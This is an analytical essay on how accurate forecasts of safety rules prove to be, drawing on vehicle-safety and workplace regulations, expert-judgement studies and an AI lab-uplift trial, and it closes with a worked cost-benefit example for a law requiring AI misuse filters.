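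The light became compulsory on new cars from the 1986 model year. Using police records from eight states, Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, estimated that it prevented 8.5 per cent of rear-end collisions in 1987. Their estimate for 1989 to 1995 was only 4.3 per cent, so the forecast was almost eight times too high.

Part of the decline after 1987 probably happened because drivers got used to the light and paid less attention to it. That is a weaker explanation for the earlier drop, from about 35 per cent in the trials to 8.5 per cent in 1987, because most cars on the road still lacked the light that year. Participants in the trials reported their own collisions, which may account for some of the gap, though Kahane and Hertz doubt that differences in data explain much of it. Three large trials agreed with each other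 and were still this far off, so a company should be cautious about relying on a two-week trial of a new warning in its AI coding tool.

The forecast of injuries was much better. NHTSA predicted that the lights would prevent 40,000 injuries a year. Kahane and Hertz put the long-term figure at 58,000 to 70,000, but their figure includes light trucks and crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA had made cautious assumptions about the number of crashes and the share of injuries the lights would prevent, which offset its error about effectiveness. OMB still lists the benefits as overestimated by a factor of eight because it compares the effectiveness percentages.

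Even at a 4.3 per cent reduction, the lights prevent about $655 million of property damage a year and cost $206 million. They would break even at about 1.4 per cent, so the rule would have been worthwhile even if the forecast had been much further off. But the lights had little or no effect on fatal crashes, so applying the average reduction to those crashes would have overestimated the lives saved.

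NHTSA's forecast for air bags was also too high, and Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002) found three reasons in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*. In 1984 the agency overestimated how well air bags work, overestimated how many people would die or be injured without them, and underestimated how many people would wear seat belts, which already prevent some of the deaths that air bags could prevent. Such errors multiply, so three errors of, for example, 40, 40 and 30 per cent would make a forecast about 2.5 times too high. Thompson and colleagues still considered air bags a reasonable investment.

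OMB compared forecasts with results for eight NHTSA rules. The table leaves out one, a change to the bumper standard.

| Rule | Forecast benefit compared with the result |
|---|---|
| Third brake light | 8 times too high |
| Air bags for front passengers as well as drivers | 4.1 times too high |
| Air bags for drivers | 2.5 times too high |
| Head restraints in light trucks | 2.1 times too high |
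| Shoulder belts in rear seats | About right |
| Side-impact protection in light trucks | 2 times too low |
| Reflective tape on heavy trucks | 2 to 3 times too low |

Agencies underestimated the benefits of only two rules in OMB's collection, those on side-impact protection and reflective tape. OMB considers NHTSA's overall record the best of the agencies it compared.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control, has clearly saved many lives, but it's less clear that it did better than forecast. In 2007 NHTSA predicted that it would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles, and rollovers by much more. The agency also expected it to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. NHTSA (2017) estimates that it saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015, or about 1,400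 a year, when many older vehicles still lacked it. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, finds that it reduced single-vehicle crashes that begin with a rollover by about 48 per cent, apparently less than NHTSA predicted for rollovers in general.

These figures measure the effect of the technology. The effect of the rule is smaller because manufacturers' plans, which NHTSA (2007) used for its baseline, implied that 71 per cent of vehicles from the 2011 model year would have had stability control anyway. If the remaining 29 per cent accounted for a proportional share of the lives saved, the rule would save roughly 1,500 to 2,800 lives a year.

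### Why forecasts go wrong

A wrong baseline can make a useless rule look successful. In 2000 OSHA issued a rule to prevent muscle and joint injuries at work. OSHA predicted that the rule would reduce these injuries from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 within ten years. Congress repealed the rule in 2001, before it had taken effect, and by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,000 anyway. If Congress had kept the rule, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look very successful. The fall shows that OSHA's baseline was too high, but it doesn't show what effect the rule would have had, so it doesn't support OMB's claim that the rule would probably have been counterproductive. Estimates for AI rules could contain the same error as OSHA's, since developers are already changing their safeguards without being told to.

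Partial compliance is another common cause. OSHA's rule for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, cost industry far less than expected, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. Many employers responded to its lead rule by giving workers protective gear, whereas OSHA had expected them to clean the air. The gear protected workers, but lead levels in the air stayed very high for years.

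Firms often comply in ways that regulators didn't foresee. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 EPA rules and found that, for nearly 70 per cent of them, firms had used substantially different methods from those the agency predicted. Someone forecasting the effect of an AI rule should therefore work out the cheapest way for a developer to comply, and then estimate how much risk that would remove. For example, a developer that has to test every "new model" might avoid the tests by releasing large changes as updates to an old one.

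The people a rule is meant to protect also change their behaviour. More of them wore seat belts than NHTSA had expected, which left less harm for air bags to prevent. Drivers grew used to the third brake light, which made the light itself less effective.

More often, technical progress makes a rule cost less than forecast. Regulators considering a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle once expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three. But progress can reduce a rule's benefits if the cleaner technology would have arrived anyway. Forecasts for the acid rain programme left out about two million tons of sulphur dioxide reductions that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have produced without the programme.

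Some errors come from how agencies write forecasts. Fraas and colleagues note that regulators may choose optimistic assumptions to make a rule look worthwhile, or cautious ones to protect it in court. Agencies also change rules late in the process without always updating their estimates. Harrington and colleagues note that industry complains when an agency underestimates costs but has little reason to correct an overestimate. AI developers who estimate the effect of their own safeguards have similar incentives and usually face less outside scrutiny.

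### Which rules researchers evaluate

The rules in these reviews are not a random sample. Fraas and colleagues observe that researchers study rules that have data available, so power stations dominate the evidence on costs. About a third of the rules in the 1999 working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, although few American rules do. Permit prices make costs easy to observe, and economists like to study markets. The organisers of the Regulatory Performance Initiative tried to avoid this problem by evaluating whole classes of rules, but gave up because data were missing.

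It's hard to say which way this skews the record. Researchers may prefer surprising results, which would make forecasts look worse than they are. But rules with good data may also have the most predictable effects, which would make forecasts look better. This selection affects NHTSA's evaluations less because the agency checks so many of its rules, and it has published a review of evaluations of 26 vehicle safety standards. Early evidence on a single measure can still be unrepresentative. When NHTSA updated its estimates for stability control, it acknowledged that the first vehicles with the technology were mostly luxury cars and expensive sport utility vehicles.

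Selection also happens before anyone evaluates a rule, because agencies are more likely to adopt rules with promising forecasts. Suppose an agency considers ten rules, each of which would prevent 100 injuries. It estimates 60 for five of them and 140 for the other five, so its estimates are right on average. If it adopts only the five rules with the higher estimates, each will prevent 40 fewer injuries than forecast, and nobody will discover that the agency underestimated the rules it rejected. Harrington and colleagues describe the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in public construction projects, where planners tend to choose the components whose costs they have underestimated.

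This could explain some of the overestimates in the reviews even if the agencies were honest. It also applies to a company that compares ten AI safeguards and adopts the one with the highest estimated effect. The company should expect that safeguard to achieve less than estimated, and the gap tends to be larger when the estimates are rough.

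## How accurate judgements of a measure's effect are

Regulators' forecasts were often too high even when they were based on crash tests or large trials. For many AI safety measures there is only expert judgement, which can be good in one respect and poor in another.

Suppose an expert predicts that three filters would cut misuse by 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and they actually cut it by 30, 20 and 10 per cent. She ranks them correctly, so a company that can afford only one filter will choose the most effective one. But her estimates are three times too high, so the company may pay far more than the filter is worth. Another expert who predicts 20 per cent for each filter would be right on average, but his estimates wouldn't help the company choose between them.

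Calibration measures whether probabilities are right. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 100 fixes a 70 per cent chance of working, about 70 of them should work. Someone choosing between measures of similar cost only needs to rank them well, but someone deciding whether to adopt any of them needs numbers that are roughly right.

### Fixes for an underwater vehicle

The closest thing to a direct test is Brito and Dawson's *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (2020), a study of the ISE Explorer, a robot submarine that travels under Arctic ice with no connection to a ship. After test dives revealed faults, five experts met in January 2010 and agreed on a probability that each planned fix would cure its fault. The operators then ran 20 more missions and recorded which faults came back. The paper lists the results for 45 faults, grouped here by the experts' rating.

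| Experts' probability that the fix would work | Faults | Faults that came back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 14 | 0 |

All five faults that came back were among the 15 that the experts had rated at 0.5 or less. If the ratings had been unrelated to the results, the chance of this would have been about one in 400. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the paper matches two of the five faults to the same new incidents. Counting those two as one fault raises the chance to about one in 140. The experts' ranking was therefore good, though the evidence comes from one panel, one type of vehicle and a handful of failures.

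The experts' calibration is much harder to judge because a fault may, by chance, not return even if its fix failed, especially since several missions lasted less than an hour. The 45 probabilities imply that 12 or 13 fixes would fail, but only five faults returned. The experts may have been too pessimistic, or some failed fixes may have gone undetected. Two faults that they had given no chance of being cured never returned. Brito and Dawson say earlier research found that experts instead overestimated how often fixes work.

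They conclude that the experts' judgements alone were not enough to predict whether a fault would return, and that the effort engineers put into the fix also mattered. They think the experts neglected effort, much as people planning a project underestimate how long it will take. The statistical support is weak because the model has two explanatory variables and only five faults recurred. An earlier version of the model with eight variables implied that faults with higher ratings were more likely to return, the reverse of what the table shows.

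The raw data support the point about effort better than the model does. Engineers spent little effort on any of the five faults. For three of them, the paper records neither the planned fix nor a different one, so their return is not evidence of whether the fix would have worked. An expert assessing an AI safeguard could make the same mistake by picturing the finished safeguard and forgetting that the company might never finish it. It helps to ask separately how likely the safeguard is to be built as planned and how likely it is to work once built. If a monitoring system has a 60 per cent chance of being built as planned, and a 90 per cent chance of working once built, the chance that it is built as planned and works is 54 per cent.

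### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A more recent study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus.

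Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the share of each group that would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, because the groups were small and opinions within them varied widely.

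The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. A 27 per cent success rate would have meant about 21 successes, but there were only four. The error for the internet group is less certain, since a 12 per cent success rate would have meant about nine successes and there were five.

The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of AI than these percentages suggest. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The overall median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within that interval. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters were probably right that AI would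 help but wrong about how much.

The virologists' main error seems to have been setting the baseline too high. They thought that nearly a third of beginners would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who know a job well forget how hard it is to learn. The two groups may have expected a similar effect from AI, since the virologists' medians with and without AI are 10 percentage points apart and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart.

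This tested whether people can predict the causal effect of AI's help, not the effect of a safeguard. The two are related because a safeguard that only blocks AI's help can't prevent more than that help adds. The median forecasts implied that a perfect filter would have lowered the success rate from 27 to 12 per cent. The trial's results implied that it would have made almost no difference with those models.

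After the forecasters learned this result, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent a year. The small fall seems reasonable, because success in the laboratory is only one step towards an epidemic. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The forecasters may have lowered their expectations of future AI too far. After they saw the result, their median forecast for the success rate with AI in a repeat of the trial was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that mid-2025 models gave participants a lot of wrong advice and made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The original forecast of 27 per cent may therefore still prove accurate for later models.

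### How soon AI would pass a virology test

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the 2025 biorisk study expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another capability the study asked about, which was strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

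An error in timing like this leads directly to an error in the estimated benefit of a safeguard. The experts put the risk at 0.3 per cent overall, and at 1.5 per cent in a world with this capability. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce it by 0.15 percentage points in the first case and 0.75 in the second. An expert could correctly judge that the safeguard halves the risk and still understate its benefit by a factor of five by using the lower baseline.

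The 1.5 per cent may be too high. Experts gave it before the laboratory trial, and they may have assumed that an AI able to beat virologists on a written test would also be a great help in the laboratory. People underestimated how soon AI would succeed on the test and overestimated its practical help, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism about AI would fix both errors.

### Predictions of behavioural experiments

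Psychology and economics offer far more data, because researchers there often ask colleagues to predict an experiment's result before publishing it. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed several of these exercises. In one, by Milkman and colleagues, practitioners predicted the effect of 53 ways to encourage gym members to exercise. In another, by DellaVigna and Pope, economists predicted how hard different kinds of reward would make people work at a dull task, pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes.

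| Experiment | Forecasters | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging gym members to exercise | 90 practitioners | 2.5 more visits a week | about 0.17 more (one every six weeks) |
| Text messages about flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 more |
| Trials by two American "nudge units" | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 points |
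| Paying for key presses two weeks late | 213 economists | 71 fewer points scored | 25 fewer |

The first three rows are averages over many treatments. A nudge unit is a team that helps governments influence people's behaviour with small changes, such as rewording a letter.

The forecasts were too high by factors of about 15, 2, 3 and 3. In the first three exercises, someone who always predicted no effect would have had a smaller average squared error than the experts. But assuming no effect would be a poor basis for decisions, because it would rule out every measure, however cheap. Text messages that lead two more people in every hundred to get vaccinated may well be worth sending, but a forecast of zero would rule them out, even though it is closer to the truth than a forecast of 4.5.

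Experience may make judgements more accurate, but not enough to prevent overestimation. The behavioural scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 points for those who had run none. This difference could be due to chance.

Experts probably overestimate effects partly because they learn from published studies. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 trials by the two nudge units, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. An expert who had read only the journals could therefore overestimate the effect of a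 nudge unit's work about sixfold. Published results on AI safeguards may mislead readers in the same way, because a developer has more reason to publish results for a filter that worked than for one that failed.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for all 100 projects posted on a forecasting website for social scientists from 2020 to 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a reason to be wary of giving confident experts more weight.

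When forecasts rank measures well but run too high, scaling them down can correct their size without changing the ranking. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good track records. Choosing how much to shrink them is harder. Dividing by three would have worked well for the nudge unit forecasts, but it would have left the gym forecasts five times too high and made the vaccination forecasts too low. Nobody has comparable results for AI safeguards that could be used to work out the right factor.

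AI models now do better at this task than the simple rules that beat the behavioural scientists. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the mean squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about half that of always predicting zero. The models' 80 per cent ranges contained the result about 80 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues' simulated cybersecurity experts, which used models available in 2025, were more certain than the human experts, so newer models may be better calibrated. But models may forecast the effects of AI safeguards less accurately, because they can learn from thousands of economics experiments and there are very few precedents for safeguards. Vivalt also found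 that forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans, which suggests that detailed questions help AI forecasters as well as human ones.

### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts are better calibrated than others, an organiser could give their judgements more weight, as in Cooke's classical model. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes how the method scores experts on test questions from their own field, and reports its results in 45 panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes.

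For each test question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If her judgements are well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45 per cent between that and her median, 45 per cent between her median and her 95th percentile, and 5 per cent above it. Her calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as hers. Narrower ranges give her a higher information score. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

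Suppose two invented experts, Dana and Emil, each answer ten test questions. Dana's four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the correct answers, which is close to the ideal, and her calibration score is 0.68. Emil's contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the correct answers fall outside his 90 per cent ranges, and his score is 0.014. Even if Emil's narrow ranges earned him twice Dana's information score, she would get about 24 times his weight, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Experts also have no reason to exaggerate their uncertainty, because very wide ranges lower the information score.

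In 27 of the 45 panels, the weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. In another 15 it gave all the weight to one person, and equal weights did best in only one. However, the organisers measured success on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Cooke and Goossens accept that any forecasting method does better on such data than on new data, and that answers to the questions that matter are hard to check, since panels exist to answer questions that nobody can settle by measurement.

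In one panel, five employees of a property investment firm answered test questions about office rents in Dutch cities and forecast rents for the firm's own buildings, which could be compared with the actual rents a year later. Across both sets of questions, the weighted combination of their answers had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. This is encouraging, but both sets were about rents. On the test questions, the medians from equal weights were also slightly closer to the true values. Cooke's method gives more weight to people with well-calibrated ranges, which doesn't always produce the best single estimate.

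The evidence is weaker when the test questions differ from the real ones. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which answers to general-knowledge questions did not predict how well experts judged matters in their own field. In a panel on space debris, the organisers tested the experts on how many pieces had entered orbit in particular past years, but wanted forecasts for the next ten. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so the test mostly failed to measure relevant knowledge. A panel on Dutch dikes used test questions about water roughly two metres above the baseline to weight judgements about water more than 3.5 metres above it. This is more sensible, but it assumes that people who understand moderate floods also understand extreme ones.

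The organiser of a panel on AI safeguards would have the same difficulty. Experts could predict what share of a red team's requests will get past a new filter next month, and their answers would help to identify who understands filters. The answers would be much less help in identifying who can judge whether a terrorist would give up after the filter refused. Cooke and Goossens suggest asking whether an expert who did badly on the test questions should still have as much influence on the real ones as an expert who did well. If so, the test questions are the wrong ones.

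Weighting can also make little difference to the result. Among Parry and colleagues' forecasters, the 15 who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all the forecasters. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. Picking the best performers left most of the disagreement because the forecasters disagreed about things the trial didn't test.

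### Why nobody can score a 0.3 per cent risk

Waiting to see whose estimate was right doesn't work for rare events. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3 per cent, the chance of getting through a 40-year career without one is 0.997⁴⁰, or 89 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 96 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two risk figures equally likely would be only 52 per cent confident in the lower one after 40 years without an epidemic. It would take about 1,500 such years to make the lower figure 20 times as likely as the higher one.

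An epidemic within those 40 years would also be only weak evidence about which figure is right. It would be three times as likely under the higher figure, so the same person would become 75 per cent confident in that figure. Someone who had estimated 0.1 per cent could reasonably reply that the epidemic was an unlikely event that happened to occur.

Testing an estimate of a safeguard's effect is harder still, because it requires years both with and without the safeguard. The isotretinoin calculation started from the same rate, 3 in 1,000. By that calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the risk would require about 16,000 years with the safeguard and 16,000 without it, with nothing else changing.

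Pooling many questions makes it somewhat easier to check estimates of small risks. A forecaster could put the risk at 0.3 per cent for each of 1,000 disasters next year, such as a particular dam failing or a particular bank collapsing. If her estimates were right, about three of the disasters should happen. If 15 did, her estimates would almost certainly be too low, provided the disasters were independent, but one financial crisis could bring down many of the banks at once. The test would also show only whether she handles small probabilities sensibly, not whether she understands AI.

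### What near-term tests can show

The alternative is to score the parts of an estimate that people can observe soon. For a filter against biological misuse, experts could predict how many red-team attempts will succeed, how many users will get around the filter in its first three months, and whether rival companies will adopt something similar. Within a year, there would be enough results to check the experts' ranking and calibration, and to see whether they systematically overestimate how well filters work, as the behavioural scientists did with nudges.

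A trial like Hong and colleagues' could test judgements about a safeguard directly. The researchers used AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. A third group could use the same models with the filters switched on, and forecasters could predict the difference in results in advance. METR (2026) puts the original trial's cost at $1.9 million and notes that most costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there, though a third group would need its own participants. The researchers would also have to count completed steps, not just final successes, because a filter can't visibly reduce a success rate that is already 5 per cent.

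Trials of this kind take time, and AI developers released four new leading models during the original trial. A result about last year's model and filter can still help identify which experts predict well, even if it no longer describes the current risk. This requires the experts to write down their predictions before the result is known, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did.

None of these tests measures the last steps of the path to harm. The participants in the laboratory trial were paid beginners, not terrorists, and the trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack, what they would do if a filter stopped them, or whether a released virus would spread. METR (2026) adds that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, since many participants are slow to learn how to use it. In the original trial, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

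Experts have to estimate how a test result would change the risk of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the internet group did. The median estimate of the annual epidemic risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. On these figures, a filter that removed the whole laboratory effect would cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points. A trial could check the fivefold effect within months, but the estimate that it would double the risk is as hard to check as the original estimate of 0.3 per cent.

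## Combining the evidence into an estimate and a decision

Estimating a measure's effect requires combining evidence from expert panels, risk models and the records of older measures. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A government is considering a law on hosted AI models, which customers use through a company's servers. The law would make companies install a filter that refuses requests for help with a catastrophic attack. It would not reach models that people download and run on their own computers. The harm is an attack that relies on an AI model and does $500 billion of damage within the first five years of the law. The government's advisers settle on these inputs:

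- If nobody uses the filter, the five-year risk of such an attack is 2 per cent.
- Hosted models account for 60 per cent of that risk.
- The law would cover companies responsible for 80 per cent of the hosted part, because some hosts are abroad.
- The filter stops 90 per cent of attackers in tests, but the advisers expect 50 per cent in ordinary use. Attackers will look for ways round it, and it may have the same blind spots as the models' own training to refuse.
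- Thirty per cent of the harm it blocks would happen by another route, such as a downloaded model.
- There is a 40 per cent chance that the companies will adopt the filter without a law.

### From 1.8 points to 0.2

The estimated reduction is less than 1.8 percentage points, the product of the 2 per cent risk and the 90 per cent test result, because each of the other inputs lowers that figure.

| Correction | Reduction in risk |
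|---|---|
| Test result applied to the whole risk | 1.80 points |
| Only 60% of the risk runs through hosted models | 1.08 points |
| The law covers 80% of that | 0.86 points |
| The filter stops 50% in ordinary use, not 90% | 0.48 points |
| 30% of the blocked harm happens another way | 0.34 points |
| 40% chance of adoption without the law | 0.20 points |

The filter accounts for 0.34 points and the law for 0.20 points. The risk is 1.87 per cent without the law and 1.66 per cent with it.

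Even 0.20 percentage points may be too high, because companies are more likely to adopt the filter without the law when the risk is high. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 3.6 or 0.4 per cent, which still averages 2 per cent. If companies would adopt the filter without the law 60 per cent of the time in the high-risk case and 20 per cent in the low-risk case, the average adoption rate is still 40 per cent, but the law's effect falls to 0.15 percentage points.

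The inputs can also affect one another. If the law covered every host, blocked attackers would have fewer places to go, so the displaced share might fall from 30 to 20 per cent. The filter would then reduce the risk by 0.48 points instead of 0.34, so a 25 per cent increase in coverage would make the reduction 43 per cent larger.

### The break-even reduction

The law would cost $300 million over the five years, including the harm done when the filter refuses legitimate requests. This figure excludes what companies would have spent on the filter without the law. An estimator who reduces the law's benefits to account for voluntary adoption, but still counts the filter's full cost, would make the law look worse than it is.

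The break-even reduction is 0.06 percentage points ($300 million divided by $500 billion). The expected reduction of 0.20 points is worth about $1 billion, or $3.40 for each dollar spent. The hasty estimate gives $30 per dollar. Both estimates support the law, but a government that believed the hasty one would choose the filter over another measure that actually returned $10 per dollar.

With the other inputs unchanged, the law's benefits equal its costs if the filter stops about 15 per cent of attackers in ordinary use. In an October 2025 report, RAND applies similar logic to AI risks and asks what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

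The $500 billion loss estimate needs as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Without such an exercise, an advocate can justify almost any measure by raising the assumed loss. If the loss were $50 trillion, the break-even reduction would be 0.0006 points, and nearly any filter would meet it. Comparing the filter's benefit per dollar with that of other measures is then more informative, because the larger loss raises the value of them all.

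### Which input matters most

The estimate is a product, so halving any one of the first four inputs halves the result. These inputs differ in how far off each could plausibly be. The table varies one input at a time and gives the value at which the law would only break even.

| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Reduction over that range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the filter | 2% | 0.2–6% | 0.02–0.60 points | 0.6% |
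| Share through hosted models | 60% | 40–80% | 0.13–0.27 points | 18% |
| Coverage | 80% | 60–90% | 0.15–0.23 points | 24% |
| Field effectiveness | 50% | 10–80% | 0.04–0.32 points | 15% |
| Displaced share | 30% | 10–60% | 0.12–0.26 points | 79% |
| Adoption without the law | 40% | 20–70% | 0.10–0.27 points | 82% |

The decision depends most on the risk without the filter, followed by field effectiveness. Only these two inputs could each reverse it on their own. Smaller errors could also reverse it in combination. For example, if the risk were 1 per cent and field effectiveness 25 per cent, the reduction would be 0.05 points and the law would not be worth its cost.

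Uncertainty about the risk matters less when the government is choosing between measures, because a higher risk makes all of them more valuable. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether an AI company should take computing power for safety work from its customers or from its other research. Lowering the reference risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 25 per cent changes the modelled risks a great deal, but the point at which research becomes the better source stays the same because it depends only on ratios between risks.

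### When a test is worth paying for

The government can't measure the risk of a $500 billion attack, but it could run a pilot to measure the filter's effectiveness. A pilot is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

Suppose the advisers' 50 per cent is an average of two possibilities. There is a one in three chance that attackers quickly learn to get round the filter, which then stops only 10 per cent of them, and a two in three chance that it stops 70 per cent. In the bad case, the law prevents about $200 million of expected damage, for a net loss of about $100 million. In the good case, it produces a net gain of $1.1 billion. A pilot that always showed which case was true would avoid the $100 million loss one time in three, so it is worth at most $33 million.

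The pilot's value depends heavily on the law's cost. If the law cost $900 million, it would still be worth passing on average, but barely.

| Pilot | Value if the law costs $300 million | Value if the law costs $900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, no delay | $33 million | $233 million |
| Right four times in five, no delay | nothing | $118 million |
| Always right, but delays the law by a year | a loss of $115 million | $165 million |

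These values exclude the pilot's cost, and the last row assumes that the law's costs and benefits are spread evenly over the five years.

The less reliable pilot is worth nothing in the cheaper case because the government should go ahead with the filter whatever the result. Even after a bad result, there would be a one-in-three chance that the filter works well, and the possible gain is more than ten times the possible loss.

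If the law is cheap, it is better to pass it and run the test during the first year. If most of the cost recurs annually, the option of repealing the law after a bad result is worth about $26 million. This works only if the government would actually repeal it. Some drug-safety programmes have lasted a long time, which is a reason to doubt that it would, so an expiry date in the law would help.

### Why the winner disappoints

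Now suppose the government invites ten companies to submit filters and plans to require the one with the highest estimated effectiveness. If each filter would really stop 30 per cent of attackers, and each estimate is typically wrong by 20 points in either direction, the highest estimate will average about 61 per cent. This is the winner's curse again, because the government picks the filter whose effectiveness was most overestimated.

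This effect is also called the optimizer's curse, a name introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). It is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option can win without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) show that when three options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The average overestimate falls to 0.54 if the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

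A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the winner's estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make it the wrong choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the government should still choose the filter with the highest one, but expect it to perform less well than estimated.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate these two problems for randomised experiments. Someone who only wants to pick the best option usually does well with the uncorrected results. Someone who wants to know whether the winner justifies its cost needs a correction. Corrections can make an estimate noisier, though, and none of the methods they tested was best for every purpose. When the options were similar, cross-fitting reduced the bias most. It uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its effect. For filters,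 this would mean choosing one with one set of attacks and testing it on a fresh set.

Choosing the measure with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. Half had fairly reliable estimates and half were speculative, with errors four times as large, but both kinds were equally good on average. Choosing the highest estimate led to a speculative project 93 per cent of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Always choosing the project with the highest estimate from the reliable half saved nearly twice as many lives. A government would face the same problem if it compared a filter that has been running for years with an untried way of training models to refuse.

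### Pulling an estimate towards the record

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to take a weighted average of the estimate and what one would have expected before seeing it. The record of similar measures can supply that prior expectation:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average of similar measures

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true results of similar measures, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the new estimate. The correction is large when the true results of similar measures vary little and the new estimate is imprecise.

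Suppose the winning filter has an estimated field effectiveness of 60 per cent, with a standard error of 20 points. Similar filters have averaged 15 per cent in ordinary use, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The weight on the new estimate is 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or 0.2, so the corrected figure is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15, or 24 per cent.

Lowering the estimate of the filter's effectiveness from the advisers' 50 per cent to 24 per cent reduces the law's effect from 0.20 to 0.10 points. The law would then prevent about $484 million of expected damage, or $1.60 for each dollar spent, so it still passes the cost-benefit test. But the 24 per cent estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points, which leaves roughly a 15 per cent chance that the filter's effectiveness is below break-even.

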